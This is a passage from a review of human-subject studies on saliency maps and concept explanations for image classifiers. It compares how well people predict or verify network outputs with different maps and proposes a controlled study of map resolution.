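Each column of $W$ describes a concept as a pattern of channels, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. If "snow" is the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "fur" is (0, 3, 1), a crop with the features (2, 3, 2) contains one unit of each. People see example crops for every concept and a map of where the concept occurs in the image. To rank the concepts by importance, the method randomly weakens them and measures how much the network's output varies.

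In one of the paper's examples, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map doesn't explain the mistake. The concepts suggest that the network recognised dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

Fel and colleagues repeated the prediction task with these explanations:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit or red fox |
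|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For the huskies, concepts with maps raised accuracy to 97.3% in the second session. The example crops alone did about as well as the best saliency map, and the maps became more useful once people knew what each one showed. Higher resolution probably isn't the reason, since the concept maps in the paper's examples come from Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps.

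The result for the foxes is harder to reconcile with the theory. If people had failed only because they didn't know what the network saw, concepts should have helped most with the foxes, but people shown concepts scored lower than people given no explanation. Perhaps the crops didn't reveal the relevant difference either. The scores for the saliency maps also come from the earlier study, so the gains could partly reflect different participants. Several researchers worked on both studies.

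### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, and most of the studies used checking tasks. They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet and two networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. They hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also tried to pick the class the network had predicted. The table gives the results for bird photographs, in percent. Random guessing would give 25% in the last four rows.

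| Answer | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the network when it was right | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Believed the network when it was wrong | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| Picked the correct class when the network was right | 71.2 | 45.6 |
| Picked the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Picked the network's class when it was right | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Picked the network's class when it was wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 |

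When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM identified its prediction about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the correct class no more often than chance. The maps were therefore almost no help in deciding whether to accept the prediction.

BagNet's result shows that a faithful map can be hard to read. BagNet adds up the values in each class's map and predicts the class with the largest total, so its maps account exactly for its scores. To identify its prediction, people only had to choose the map with the most red and the least blue. They chose correctly half the time when BagNet was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, probably because the maps for the leading classes looked similar.

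Kim and colleagues take the 67.2% as a sign of confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction once they see an explanation for it. However, the study had no group without explanations, because people shown an image with no class name or map would have had nothing to judge. People may accept most predictions by default, so the figure doesn't show how much the maps increased their belief.

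Participants valued the explanations enough to want a network without them to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which gives unreliable answers. This is less of a problem when people choose between four classes, because that task has a right answer.

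Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a ResNet-34's labels were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw one kind of explanation. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the rest slightly to make the network fail.

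| Added explanation | ImageNet, accuracy (%) | Dog breeds, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. A separate network produces the map of the most eye-catching object, without using the classifier. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that people benefited from the information the maps gave about the classifier. Three similar training images from the predicted class helped more than Grad-CAM, perhaps because people could see for themselves whether the label fitted.

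### When a convincing map raises trust

On the altered dog photographs, seeing either a map or similar images tended to make people accept the network's wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues note that the maps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body rather than a specific feature that might explain the label. This is an argument for finer maps, because a viewer could more easily reject a label if the map highlighted an ear that didn't match it.

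But their main study couldn't test this because it included no pixel-level maps. They had tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study and dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Plain gradients were among the most useful maps for the leaves, so whether people can read a pixel-level map seems to depend on the task.

A review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), reports that saliency maps led people to agree with wrong or uncertain predictions. Some studies found that maps improved performance, more found no effect, and several found that they worsened it. In a study of other kinds of decisions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made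 them significantly more confident.

Some maps do seem to help people judge whether a network's answer is right. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a network answered questions about documents and highlighted the evidence. Participants reliably told its right answers from its wrong ones, and could often recover the right answer from the highlighted evidence alone. This is probably because people can read highlighted text and check it against the question, which they can't do with a highlighted ear in an image.

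### Automatic scores and human performance

If localisation or deletion scores predicted how well people do with a map, researchers could skip these experiments. So far they don't.

| Study | Automatic score | Human result | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pointing game, overlap with the object | Confidence in the prediction | Near zero |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Pointing game, overlap with the object | Accuracy in checking labels | Correlations from −0.12 to 0.22 |
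| Colin and colleagues | Deletion | Accuracy in predicting outputs | Weak, possibly negative |

Nguyen and colleagues compared scores for individual ImageNet and dog photographs that the network had classified correctly. People often gave the right answer even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object anyway. A map can therefore be accurate even when a checking task shows only a weak correlation.

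For the huskies and the leaves, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. This result is more surprising, since a faithful map ought to help people predict a network. One possible reason is that a deletion score doesn't depend on whether people can understand the map. Another is that deletion tests can favour particular map shapes and ways of hiding pixels. In either case, a better deletion score for an upsampled map is not evidence that people will understand the network better.

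### Comparing maps with radiologists

In medicine, researchers often judge maps by whether experts agree with them. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven saliency methods on 668 chest X-rays and ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, to show how closely experts agree.

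Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower on average than that of the second group of radiologists. For lung lesions, it was 76% lower. The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular, and sometimes merged several separate findings into one large area. The researchers suspect this is because the maps have only 14 by 14 cells, each of which covers a square about 143 pixels wide when stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

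A finer grid alone did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients assigns a value to every pixel, but the researchers smoothed its maps with a 100-pixel window before measuring overlap. Radiologists also disagree about where a finding ends. Even for enlarged hearts, where they agreed most, the overlap was only 0.72 out of 1.

Agreement with radiologists measures a map's plausibility. Saporta and colleagues explain that a low score could mean that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the X-ray (as the bone classifier seemed to do with plaster casts), that the map failed to show what the classifier relied on, or both. A map can therefore score low even if it correctly shows what the classifier relied on.

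Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that classifies chest X-rays, at an average of 4.39 out of 5. The network had classified all the images correctly, so the ratings don't show how convincing its maps look when it is wrong.

Measuring what doctors do with a map is more informative, but the study's design matters. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Some of this gain may have come from seeing the same images twice. The map also marks a suspected tumour, so a plain circle around the same spot might have helped just as much.

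### Studies that come close to varying resolution

None of the user studies described here varied resolution alone while keeping the network fixed. Colin and colleagues kept each network fixed but compared different saliency methods. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* showed plain gradient maps from three networks trained in different ways on the same kinds of images, so a clearer map there may reflect a different network.

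Two other studies from 2026 had people perform tasks that reward a map for marking an object clearly:

- In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from the parts of the image that a map had left visible. They then chose the clearest and most accurate maps, with instructions to avoid ones that were too broad. These tasks measure recognition and preference, and the instructions favour compact maps.
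- In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people guessed from a heat map which class a model was focusing on, with or without a method for cleaning up the map. A map that outlined the named object would do well even if the model had relied on the background.

It is technically easy to vary a map's resolution while keeping the network fixed. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (2016) did this by stopping an LRP-like backward pass at different layers. It suggests that a pathologist could use a coarse map to find malignant tissue and a fine one to verify the classifier's decision. A prediction task could test this proposal.

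### A study with four groups

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides a good model. Its participants learned to predict how an AI classifies time series, using heat maps that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person saw only one level, and nothing else about the task changed. A study of resolution could work in the same way, with people assigned at random to one of four groups:

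| Group | Map | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| No map | None | What people learn from the images and labels alone |
| Coarse | CAM stretched by bilinear interpolation | What the coarse features already show |
| Fine | CAM from the same features after image-guided upsampling | — |
| Sharp control | Equally sharp map with no information about the network | The effect of crisp edges |

To make the sharp control, researchers could reduce a map of eye-catching areas to the CAM's grid. They would then replace its values with those from another photograph's CAM, keeping the cells in the same order from highest to lowest, and apply the same upsampler. If the upsampler sets its weights from the photograph alone, edges can appear in the same places in both sharp maps.

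The study would have two parts:

1. People study images with the network's labels and their group's maps, then predict its labels for new images without maps. Half of the labels are wrong throughout.
2. People see further images with labels and maps, and say how likely each label is to be correct, from 0% to 100%.

The main result of the first part is the difference in accuracy between the fine and coarse groups. If the fine group did better than both the coarse group and the sharp control group, the added detail would have helped people understand the network. If the fine and sharp control groups did equally well, any advantage over the coarse group would have come from the maps' sharp appearance.

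The second part measures over-trust. Suppose people without maps average 75% confidence in correct labels and 55% in wrong ones, while people with fine maps average 85% and 70%. The fine maps would have raised confidence in wrong labels by 15 points and narrowed the gap between right and wrong labels from 20 points to 15. If the sharp control had the same effect, crisp edges alone would be enough to cause over-trust.

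Researchers should run the study on at least two networks, one that relies on a large area such as snow and one that relies on a planted cue smaller than a map cell. Colin and colleagues' results suggest that a coarse map would be enough for people to predict what the snow network will do.

It would also need more people than earlier studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

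$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, $\sigma$ was between about 6 and 11 points. With a value of 10, groups of 30, the size that Colin and colleagues used, can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 175 people per group, or 700 in total for each network. At the $1.40 that Colin and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about $1,000.

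Researchers could also test the finest detail directly by adapting a task from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), in which people saw two sets of image patches and predicted which would give the network more confidence in its original label. Researchers could instead show people two copies of a photograph that differ only in which half of one cell is hidden. A bilinear map gives people little help choosing between them, so the fine map should have a clear advantage if its detail shows what the network uses.
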